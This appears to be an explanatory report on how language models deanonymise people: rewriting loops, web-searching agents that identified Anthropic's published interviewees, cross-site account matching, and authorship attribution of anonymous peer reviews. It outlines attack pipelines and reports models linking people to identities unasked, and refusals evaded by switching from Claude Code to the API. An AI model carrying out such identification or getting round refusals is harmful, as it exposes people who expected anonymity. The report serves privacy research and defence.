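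| Round | GPT-4o | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "even vending machines are built into apartment walls in some places" | "vending machines are sometimes installed inside walls in certain buildings" |
| 3 | "even vending machines are built into building walls in some places" | "machines can sometimes be found in unusual places" |
| 5 | "vending machines are sometimes built into structures" | "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places" |

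Kim and colleagues report that the location was still inferable after several rounds. They do not say which of these versions revealed it, but GPT-4o's versions suggest a reason. GPT-4o removed "here" and made the description of the walls vaguer each time, but it kept the vending machines, which were the main clue. SEAL dropped the vending machines by the third round and the whole observation by the fifth. Nobody could infer Japan from SEAL's last version, but the comment was no longer worth posting.

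GPT-4o at least had a guesser that could suggest Japan. A guardian that did not connect vending machines with any country would have had no reason to change the sentence, just as the guardian of the safety memo had no reason to delete the mention of the flood.

When GPT-4o tried to hide personal traits from another copy of itself for up to six rounds, it failed on 14% of the ordinary comments and 40% of the hard texts. The standard was lenient, because a rewrite could succeed just by making the guesser less certain. Kim and colleagues found that in the failures, the overall story usually revealed the trait, such as a description of someone's working day, and changing a few words could not hide it.

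### What the averages leave out

A single utility score can make a rewrite look better than it is. SEAL's 0.86 on the ordinary comments is the average of 0.997 for readability, 0.925 for adding nothing new and only 0.665 for preserving the meaning. A sentence about things in unexpected places scores well on the first two measures. GRASP's most private rewrites of the same comments scored 0.42 for preserving the meaning.

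The privacy score also averages over traits that SEAL hides to very different degrees. After three rounds of SEAL, the reader's accuracy on the ordinary comments had fallen from 46.3% to 0.7% for location and from 65.2% to 7.9% for occupation. It was still 62.2% for relationship status, and for age it had risen slightly, from 40.6% to 45.5%. Accuracy for sex was 49.2%, close to chance, so the rewriting had probably hidden that trait almost completely, even though the score counts about half of the guesses as leaks. SEAL could therefore work well for a user who mainly wants to hide their city, but it is unsuitable for hiding age.

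Averages also hide how leaks are distributed across users. Suppose one guardian exposes two of the eight traits for every user, while another exposes all eight for one user in four and none for the rest. Both get the same score, because each leaves a quarter of all traits exposed.

The tests of SEAL and GRASP make this harder to see because they score each comment separately. The 723 comments come from 25 invented people, about 29 each, and a real reader could open a user's profile and read them all. If a guardian hid someone's city in 95% of comments, and its failures were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of 29 comments revealed it, though the reader would still have to recognise which guess to trust. Staab and colleagues instead gave the reader each user's whole profile, which may partly explain why their guardian left more traits exposed.

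Finally, these tests look for a fixed list of traits, but other facts can also identify a person. In an example that Staab and colleagues discuss, a Reddit user mentions walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The name refers to a performance in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. A guardian could hide the city, which is on the list, but leave in that the writer was a student who saw the show in person. That fact narrows the candidates far more than age or sex would, and a reader with web access could combine it with others.

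## Interview transcripts: identification by models that search the web

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic launched Interviewer, a tool that uses its Claude model to interview people, and published 1,250 transcripts of professionals discussing how they use AI. The interviewees were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts. The script for the general workforce also included a promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

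The AI interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. Projects are strong quasi-identifiers because few people have applied a particular method to a particular problem, and they usually publish the work under their own names, so a reader can look it up.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had her first results within a day. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes the attack only in outline, to avoid helping anyone repeat it. One language model picked out the 24 scientists who had mentioned published work, and another searched the web for the publications. The search produced seven high-confidence matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while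 a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a few people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

The seventh scientist's main project still seemed to be under review. The model had found earlier papers by nearly the same team, so the match will probably become easy once the new paper appears, even if models don't improve.

### What Anthropic had promised

Li reported her findings to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested hiding the dataset and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description but done nothing more.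 A spokesperson later said that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" where research normally requires anonymity, according to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026).

If Anthropic did not intend the redaction to protect anyone, the case does not show that it misjudged what readers could infer. Anthropic left most of that judgement to the interviewees, who had to decide mid-conversation what a stranger with a search engine could infer from each answer. Li points out that people reveal themselves gradually as an AI interviewer asks follow-up questions, and may not notice how much they have said in total. Some of the scientists criticised their collaborators or doubted their own technical skills, so they probably did not expect colleagues to recognise them.

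### How many of the matches are right?

Three other teams, two of them including Li, have since attacked the same transcripts.

| Attack | Transcripts tried | Matches accepted | Basis for accepting a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | Li compared transcript and publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | The researchers compared transcript and academic profile |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same name came up in at least three of four runs |
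| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | Experts reviewed the evidence; a small group, such as a paper's authors, also counted |

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used a single agent, a model that plans and carries out its own web searches. The agent named 11 scientists and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers rejected two of the 11 because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, leaving nine and a precision of 82%. With so few guesses, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. No interviewee has confirmed a match, and the researchers say they cannot fully verify the accuracy of their attack or Li's.

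Wen and Li repeated the search, which removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that a model makes every time. They therefore built their 822 synthetic interviews, for which they knew the right answers. They started with people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum for question-and-answer sessions, and had a model write interviews in the style of Anthropic's. Thirty human judges could not tell these from the real ones.

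The synthetic interviews suggest why scientists were the easiest to identify in the real collection. The readers named an average of 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors, counting only confident guesses. A professor's employer, field and list of papers often fit only one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. These percentages do not apply to the general public, because everyone in the collection had chosen to be visible online.

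The readers' main difficulty was finding the right page. When the interviewee's name appeared in the search results, the readers identified the person 91% of the time. But even for the most successful reader, the name appeared in the results for only 53% of transcripts. A better search tool could therefore let the same model identify many more people.

### Matching accounts across websites

A web agent is hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how the search engine ranks its results. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built an attack that searches a fixed collection of profiles. It has four stages:

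1. **Extract.** A language model reads everything a person has posted and summarises what it reveals, such as their jobs, interests and home city.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shortlists the profiles closest to the target's.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and picks one or none. A stronger model checks the choice.
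4. **Calibrate.** The model rates its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen level. Raising the level improves precision but lowers recall.

The researchers tested the attack on 987 people with both LinkedIn profiles and accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. For each person, the attack had to find the right account among about 89,000. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum. Before the test, a language model deleted those links, names and other direct identifiers. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix attack to use 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

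| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All four stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack found about 445 of the 987 people, and the older method found one. That precision allows only four or five wrong matches alongside the 445 correct ones, so one or two extra errors can change the recall considerably. A separate experiment in the same paper, with the same number of candidates, had a recall of 33.0% at 99% precision.

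The older method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for long lists of ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a classical matching method on the original Netflix data. Given very little information about each subscriber, the agents identified 79.2% of subscribers and the classical method identified 56.0%. The main advantage of language models is therefore that they can use ordinary prose, which older methods could barely use.

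### How far the test results apply

Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures probably overstate the risk to a typical user. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide their identity, so their comments may reveal more than those of someone who is, even after the link is deleted.

They argue that precision should carry over better, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. But precision also depends on how many of the people an attacker looks for are there to be found. Everyone in the Hacker News test had an account among the 89,000. A real attacker will often search for someone who has none, and any match is then wrong. The paper gives the relationship as

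precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the collection. Of these targets, the attack matches a share T to the correct account and a share F to the wrong one. Of the targets without an account, it matches a share W to somebody else's.

The researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them, and tried to match the two. They also included about 5,000 users who had no second part to find. They calculate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

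That estimate is much less certain than it sounds. At those values, W could be no higher than about one in a million, and a test on 5,000 people cannot measure an error rate that low. Even if the attack made no false matches among them, W could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would put precision under 2%. The attack is therefore most dangerous to people the attacker already has reason to think are in the collection, such as employees who may have written an anonymous review of their company.

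### Cheaper investigations

Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the cost. Running their agent on one profile cost between $1 and $4. For a later paper, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues had agents research consenting volunteers using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents answered questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. One agent worked out a home address from an email domain that abbreviated the street name and house number.

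These agents knew whom they were researching, so the study did not test anonymity. But it shows how little effort a reader now needs to acquire background knowledge. A guardian who thinks "nobody would bother to look that up" is relying on an outdated estimate of that effort.

Model developers could train their models to refuse such requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because each stage of their attack looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes link people to their identities even when nobody asked them to.

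Wen and Li tested a simple safeguard, an instruction telling the model not to identify anyone. It cut the average success rate on 143 synthetic transcripts from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the effect varied widely between models. In 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it. A reader who wants to identify someone would also leave the instruction out.

### Rewriting transcripts for a reader with web access

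Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tried to repair the released interviews. They took the 53 transcripts whose interviewees an attack had already identified and rewrote them with a method called AURA:

1. **Find what gives the person away.** A model with web search tries to identify the interviewee. Another model uses the evidence to list the kinds of detail that helped, such as a research area or an unusual set of software tools. AURA adds these to the eight standard traits from the Reddit tests.
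2. **Mark the risky passages.** The adversarial anonymisation loop runs for up to five rounds. AURA compares the result with the original and marks every passage that changed.
3. **Fill the gaps again.** A model writes four sets of replacements for the marked passages and leaves everything else as it was. AURA picks the set that reveals least and uses utility only to break ties.

To measure utility, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about what the interviewee said. For example, a pair might link "health services researcher" with "checks AI output by hand". A pair counted as preserved only if both facts could still be recovered from the rewritten text. This is a fairly strict test, because researchers who use interviews often want to know what kind of person holds an opinion.

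The table shows how many of the 53 interviewees each reader identified. A reader succeeded if the right person appeared anywhere among its suggestions. Presidio is Microsoft's free redaction tool, and "one request" means asking a model to anonymise the transcript in a single step.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
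| One request, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One request, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation with GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, eight traits | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, longer list | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-27B, eight traits | 5 | 9 | 4 | 74.7% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-27B, longer list | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
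| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |

None of the three readers refused to identify anyone.

Detailed instructions protected people less well than short ones. The detailed instructions specified exactly what the model should generalise, but also that it should keep the rest as intact as possible, and it seems to have kept too much as a result.

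DP-MLM replaces words at random, using a language model to favour words that fit the context. At ε = 10 it turned the text into gibberish, which stopped every reader from identifying anyone but also destroyed every pair of facts. The ε applies to each word, so the formal guarantee for a whole transcript is almost meaningless. At ε = 100 more of the meaning survived, but the text was still less useful than after adversarial anonymisation, and the readers identified people about as often.

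### Knowing which details to look for

Lengthening the list of risky details helped more than changing the guardian's model. With GPT-4.1 as the guardian, the three readers made 32 identifications in total when AURA looked only for the eight standard traits, and 10 when it used the longer list. With either of two Qwen models small enough to run locally, the readers made 11 identifications with the longer list. The choice of model mattered more with the short list, where the totals were 18 and 20 for the Qwen models, both lower than GPT-4.1's 32.

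Each of these counts covers only 53 transcripts, so small differences between them could be due to chance. Seven identifications out of 53, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 25%. But the longer list reduced the count for every reader and every guardian, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

The small guardians received the extra details rather than finding them. For the Qwen versions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the web and supplied the list. A weak guardian can therefore do well if a capable model first shows it which details could identify people. However, the search itself reduces privacy, because the search engine receives queries based on the original transcript.

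Wen and Li found that a small model can also learn from earlier attacks. A larger model studied what the readers had searched for and found, then marked passages as risky. Wen and Li trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on those passages. The test used the same 143 synthetic transcripts, which are easier to identify than average. The table shows the average for 12 set-ups and the result for Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

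| Change to the transcript | Identified on average | Identified by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio masks names and a model paraphrases the rest | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Small trained model chooses passages to delete | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The small model deleted about six times as much text as Presidio, but less than 3% of each transcript. Training raised the share of its selected text that overlapped with the larger model's choices from 20% to 77%. It still missed about half of what the larger model had marked, and Kimi K3 could still name more than half of the interviewees.

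Several reasoning models detected an inconsistency when given false details, attributed it to a transcription error and still named the right person. When false details do work, they may also lead a reader to accuse someone else.

### Choosing a reader for the test

A guardian choosing one model to test a release might have picked GPT-5.1 over GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from a later generation. After Presidio redacted the transcripts, GPT-5.1 identified 26 of the 53 interviewees and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. The guardian would have concluded that about half of the transcripts were exposed, when at least three-quarters were.

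GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well as the other two readers on every text that a language model or Presidio had edited, but GPT-5.1 identified more people from the garbled text that DP-MLM produced at ε = 30, 50 and 70. Gemini 3 Flash did worst overall, but it used different search tools, so its score may reflect the tools as much as the model. A guardian therefore cannot rely on testing only against the largest or best-regarded reader.

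Li and colleagues do not claim that AURA protects anyone against future models. They repeated some of their attacks two or three months later and got almost the same results, but they used the same attacking models. Their 53 transcripts also came from people whom an existing attack had identified. A better model may be able to identify people in some of the other 1,197 transcripts, and nobody has tested whether AURA would hide them.

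## Anonymous peer reviews: naming the author from one text

The models that identified Anthropic's interviewees could search the web. Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples, so anything it knew about the author had to come from its training.

Their largest collection was the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. The organisers removed the reviewers' names to protect them from retaliation by authors whose papers they had rejected.

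The conference never revealed who wrote which review, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference's programme and had access to the names. He ran these tests himself and did not show the reviews to his colleagues.

### What a weaker model would have missed

| Reader | Reviewer named correctly | Approximate number of reviews | Compared with Fable 5.2 |
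|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 8,400 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 7,390 | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 5,710 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 3,380 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 820 | 10% |

These scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. When Daumé required an exact match, Fable 5.2 still got 50.2%.

Suppose a conference today wanted to test similar reviews before sending them out. Because reviews are confidential, it might well choose DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only one of the five models it could run on its own computers. It would find about 820 exposed reviews and conclude that about 95% were safe. Fable 5.2 would expose ten times as many. DeepSeek's confidence ratings would not help the conference find the rest. On the public texts that Desai and colleagues also tested, DeepSeek's confidence rating was at least 25% for 72% of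 its answers, and only 7% of those answers were right.

A trial on one kind of text can also mislead a guardian about another kind. GPT-6.1 Sol named the author in 23% of 206 short stories, slightly more than Opus 5.5 or Argon. But Sol named the reviewer in only 9% of 398 peer reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files, while Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the reviewer in about 41%.

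Human testers may do no better than a weaker model. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Gloire and Mitra had people and language models pick the author of a short scientific text from a list of experts in closely related fields. The people were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

The ICML organisers had also published a list of 3,672 reviewers, to thank them. When Daumé gave Fable 5.2 this list along with 2,000 of the reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84%. Fable 5.2 named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews written by someone on the list. The list narrows the set of candidates but doesn't show who wrote any particular review.

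### Results on recent public texts

Desai and colleagues also collected texts that appeared after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, including 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals. They removed the reviewers' names before the test. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 78% of the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals. Across all the journals, it named the reviewer of 39%, excluding reviews that Pangram, an AI-text detector, had labelled as machine-written. Reviewers for *Nature* journals tend to be prominent, which probably explains much of the difference.

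The Reddit task was to name the account that posted a comment of at least 200 words. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of 1,258 comments. Opus 5.5, which is only seven weeks older, did so for 17%. The results varied widely between forums. Fable 5.2 was right for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology.

These comments were already public under the writers' usernames, so the test did not expose anything new. The danger is to people who post from a second account or send an unsigned complaint to an employer, and they may write more carefully than they do on their main account. Finding someone's username also doesn't by itself reveal their legal name, although methods for matching accounts across websites can sometimes do so.

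Fable 5.2's confidence ratings, like those in Wen and Li's interview tests, show which answers to trust. Across all the public texts, 27% of its answers were right. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A reader who ignored the other answers would lose only about a fifth of the correct names. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence.

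A reader can also ask more than once. In five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right author every time for 25% of comments and at least once for 37%. A guardian that ran the test once would find about 31% of comments exposed. The reader would still need to recognise which of the five answers was correct.

### Exposure in training

The strongest pattern in the results is that models identify people whose writing they have probably seen a lot of. AI companies don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues measured exposure indirectly. For Reddit, they counted how often each person had posted in the same forum over a year. For short stories, they counted ratings of the author's books on Goodreads, a book-review site.

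| Author of the text | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in the forum that year | 2% | 0% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts | 13% | 7% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% | 36% |
| Story writer with no Goodreads profile | 4% | 0% |
| Story writer with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% | 21% |
| Story writer with more than a million ratings | 100% | 100% |

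The last row covers only 15 stories by five authors, but the trend is clear throughout. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by Berman, Chang and colleagues, independently supports it. When asked who wrote a quotation, models were more accurate for authors whose names had more Google results, and this correlation was strongest in the most accurate models.

Desai and colleagues measured familiarity more directly by showing each model only a name or username and asking it to rate how familiar it was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none of those by people it rated 0. The ratings also predicted identification better than the outside measures did. Across pairs of Reddit accounts in which Opus 5.5 identified one and not the other, it had rated the identified account as more familiar about 89% of the time, counting ties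 as half. The identified account was the more active one only 78% of the time.

Familiarity seems to involve more than recognising a name. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two imitation comments for each of 565 accounts. A separate run of Opus 5.5 attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 45% of the accounts that the model both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. The imitations might not have convinced a human reader, but the test suggests that the model has a usable record of how some people write.

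#### Can a guardian use familiarity as a warning?

A guardian could ask a model about each author before releasing anything. This would take little compute, and one model's ratings of authors predict another model's success at naming them. Opus 5.5 named 35% of the public reviewers whom Argon rated at least 1.5, and 4.5% of the others.

The warning fails when the reader can identify more people than the guardian can. Argon rated the writers of only 85 of the 1,258 Reddit comments at 1.5 or higher, so a guardian using that threshold would have passed the other 1,173. Fable 5.2 named the right account for about 387 comments. Even if those included all 85 that Argon would have flagged, about 300 comments that Fable 5.2 could trace to an account would have passed the check.

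#### Reasoning effort and length

Extra reasoning helped Opus 5.5, Argon and Fable 5.2 most with accounts they knew slightly. On these accounts, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Argon between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. On unfamiliar accounts, Opus 5.5 gained half a point and Argon gained 3.5 points. Opus 5.5 also gained 12 points on the accounts it knew best, where Fable 5.2 gained nothing.

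The main tests did not use the highest settings, so they may understate what a determined reader could do. For the accounts that were slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, most of the improvement came from raising the setting from high, which the main tests used, to maximum.

Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories. A model may need far fewer words to identify a very well-known writer. The journalist Kelsey Piper describes an informal test in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Given 125 words of her unpublished column, Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the likeliest author, while ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed another writer. Opus 4.7 needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to recognise her, although she had published no fantasy.

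### Clues in content and style

The easiest clue to remove is a reviewer's reference to their own papers. Fable 5.2 named the author of 80% of the public reviews that contained such a reference and 17% of those that did not. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one, and about three-quarters of the reviews whose author it named did not. A guardian that deleted every self-citation would therefore have left most of those authors identifiable.

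Another possibility is that the models merely guess who works on a subject. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving Opus 5.5 less of the text:

| What Opus 5.5 received | Right name |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract of the paper under review | 2% of reviewers |
| The full review | 28% of reviewers |
| Five keywords describing a paper | An author of 12% of papers |
| The paper's title and abstract | An author of 53% of papers |
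| The paper's full main text | An author of 76% of papers |

A review's subject alone reveals almost nothing about who wrote it. For papers, the subject accounts for a large part of the result, though this test used only 34 papers and counted naming any one of a paper's authors as a success.

The models' explanations usually combine content with style. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* wrote that they were "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 combined this with the review's specialist argument about economic growth and happiness, its British spelling and its slightly non-native syntax, and named the right person. Each clue was a quasi-identifier. A guardian could delete the self-description, but it would also have to recognise that the reviewer's position in an academic debate was identifying.

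Treating such explanations as a list of what to delete is risky. When Desai and colleagues had a model check the outside facts in explanations of the ICML answers, it found evidence for 96% of the facts it could assess. This shows that the facts were mostly true, but not that they led the model to the name. Piper thought some of the reasons models gave for identifying her were nonsensical, and she suspects that models pick up subtle habits of prose and invent a justification afterwards. If she is right, a guardian could remove every clue in the explanation and still leave the one that identified the author. The adversarial loop has the same weakness, although it tests the edited text again.

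### Paraphrasing as a defence

If style exposes an author, another model can try to change it. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary paraphrasing, which may leave the author's style intact. Desai and colleagues told Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. Argon wrote two new versions of every text, and then Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to name the authors. The "after" columns show the average result for the two versions.

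| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Paraphrasing removed more than three-fifths of the successful identifications for the private reviews, but only a tenth to a fifth for papers and stories. The surviving clues were mainly in the content, which Argon had been told to preserve. This fits the results for papers, since the title and abstract alone were often enough to identify an author. Well-known authors also remained easy to recognise. Of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 identified the author of 32 before paraphrasing and an average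 of 27.5 after.

The test covered only a small capability gap. Opus 5.5 was better than Argon at naming Reddit users and ICML reviewers, but about equal on the private reviews. The test left out the ICML reviews, and Fable 5.2, the strongest reader, was not tested on the rewritten texts. If paraphrasing left Fable 5.2 with the same share of its Reddit successes as it left Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 would still name the writers of about 19% of the paraphrased comments, a higher rate than Opus 5.5 managed with the originals. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a better reader might rely on different clues.

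Argon also worked without the feedback that the adversarial loop provides, so a more thorough guardian could probably do better.

Letting a model write the whole text seems to hide the author much better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 45% of the public reviews that Pangram labelled as human and 3.5% of those it labelled as AI-written. People who rely on AI for their reviews may also be less well known, so the writing may not explain the whole difference. A conference that asks for an expert's judgement may get little of it from an AI-written review.

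The models' refusals offered little protection, because someone who meets a refusal through one interface can try another. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the developer API.

### Who is still hard to identify

Most people have not published enough for this attack to work. Even among ICML reviewers, who write research papers for a living, it named the wrong person or no one for 44.5% of reviews. In the private collection, Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior reviewers from 66% of their ordinary reviews, compared with 23% for the other four contributors. The ICML results are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on, for example, hospital staff who fill in an anonymous survey and have never published anything.

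Memorisation probably doesn't explain the successes. It cannot explain the ICML results, and all the public texts appeared after Opus 5.5's release. Memorisation is slightly harder to rule out for the other models. Between 8% and 28% of the public texts predate the release of Sol, Argon or DeepSeek, depending on the model. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the collection ended, though its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026. These dates don't affect its lead over Opus 5.5 on the ICML reviews.

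However, the models had an advantage over any reader in 2020, because many of the reviewers presumably kept publishing under their own names, and models trained in 2026 could learn from those later papers. A reviewer who was obscure when the conference removed their name may have become recognisable since. Deleting old posts or papers now would not remove what existing models have learned from them.

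Accuracy scores also miss partial exposure. Piper gave Opus 4.7 passages by friends who had published little, and it failed to name them. But when given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member of the channel, both close friends of the writer. Both guesses would count as wrong, but someone who knew the group could use them to narrow the search to a few people.

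## Small models that clean text before a larger model reads it

Sometimes the person releasing a text wants a stronger model to read it. A lawyer may ask a cloud chatbot to shorten a contract, or an engineer may paste in a fault report and ask what went wrong. The prompt goes to the provider's servers, and the provider may keep it, possibly beyond the stated deletion period. As Grötzner and Tippe point out in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026), litigation has forced OpenAI to keep logs it would normally have deleted.

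A user can run a small model on their own computer to remove sensitive details from a prompt before sending it to a cloud model. The small model is the guardian, and the reader is the cloud model or anyone who can use such a model to search the provider's logs. The guardian is almost certainly weaker than the reader, since a user whose local model was just as good would have little reason to use the cloud. The provider usually knows who the account holder is, so the guardian mainly protects the patients, clients and business secrets mentioned in the prompt. It must also leave enough detail for the cloud model to give a useful answer.

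### Detectors of names and numbers

The simplest guardians look for known kinds of identifiers. Presidio, the redaction tool that did poorly on the interview transcripts, uses fixed patterns to catch anything with a regular format, such as an email address or a card number. It also uses a small language-processing model to label words that look like the names of people, places or organisations. Presidio takes about 0.03 seconds per prompt. In Grötzner and Tippe's tests, it missed employee numbers and project codes because they fitted none of its categories. It also damaged a line of code by mistaking part of it for a web address.

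In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that also uses the surrounding words to decide what is private. It is small enough to run on a laptop and labels eight kinds of detail, including private people's names, addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords. On a standard test, it found 98% of the private details.

The model card from OpenAI (2026) shows how much the filter depends on helpful context. The filter's recall for phone numbers was 92% when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came just before the number, 57% when the phrase came afterwards, and 32% with no such phrase.

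Another test required one step of reasoning. A user says that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number, chats about other things, and then writes that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. The further apart the two remarks were, the more often the filter missed the number. Identifying a plant from mentions of a ferry and a flood takes more steps, and neither clue belongs to any of the eight categories.

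OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". The model card lists possible misuses, including treating whatever the filter leaves unmarked as safe to release. According to the card, the filter often keeps details that have no strong link to a person. Most quasi-identifiers are details of this kind.

### Identifiers removed and people still exposed

Tests of detectors usually report the share of identifiers found, which can be a poor measure of how many people remain identifiable. Suppose a text contains 20 details about a woman and a tool removes 17 of them, or 85%. If the other three are her sex, ZIP code and full birth date, they could still identify her, because Sweeney estimated that those three details are enough to single out most Americans. A tool that removed only those three would score 15% but might protect her better.

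In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the share of people who could still be identified after cleaning. They took the traits of 100 real but unnamed people from a US census survey and invented matching names and contact details. GPT-4.1 then wrote conversations, such as medical appointments, that mentioned some of these details. After a tool had cleaned each text, GPT-4.1 tried to infer what was missing. A person counted as identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or if the quasi-identifiers it got right gave a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population.

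| Guardian | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), one request | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one request | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Adversarial loop, told exactly what to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Adversarial loop, told a third of what to hide | 44% | 64% | 22% |

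Azure did well partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. The last two rows use the same method and model (GPT-4.1) and differ only in how much information the guardian was given about what to look for. AURA, the method for repairing interview transcripts, also improved most when it received a longer list of risky details.

The last column makes the texts look safer than they are. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose combined quasi-identifiers would almost always single them out, so a reader that inferred every implied detail would identify nearly everyone. The 32% in the first row mostly reflects what GPT-4.1 failed to infer. Because of how these people were chosen, none of the figures applies to an average person, whose details would be less distinctive.

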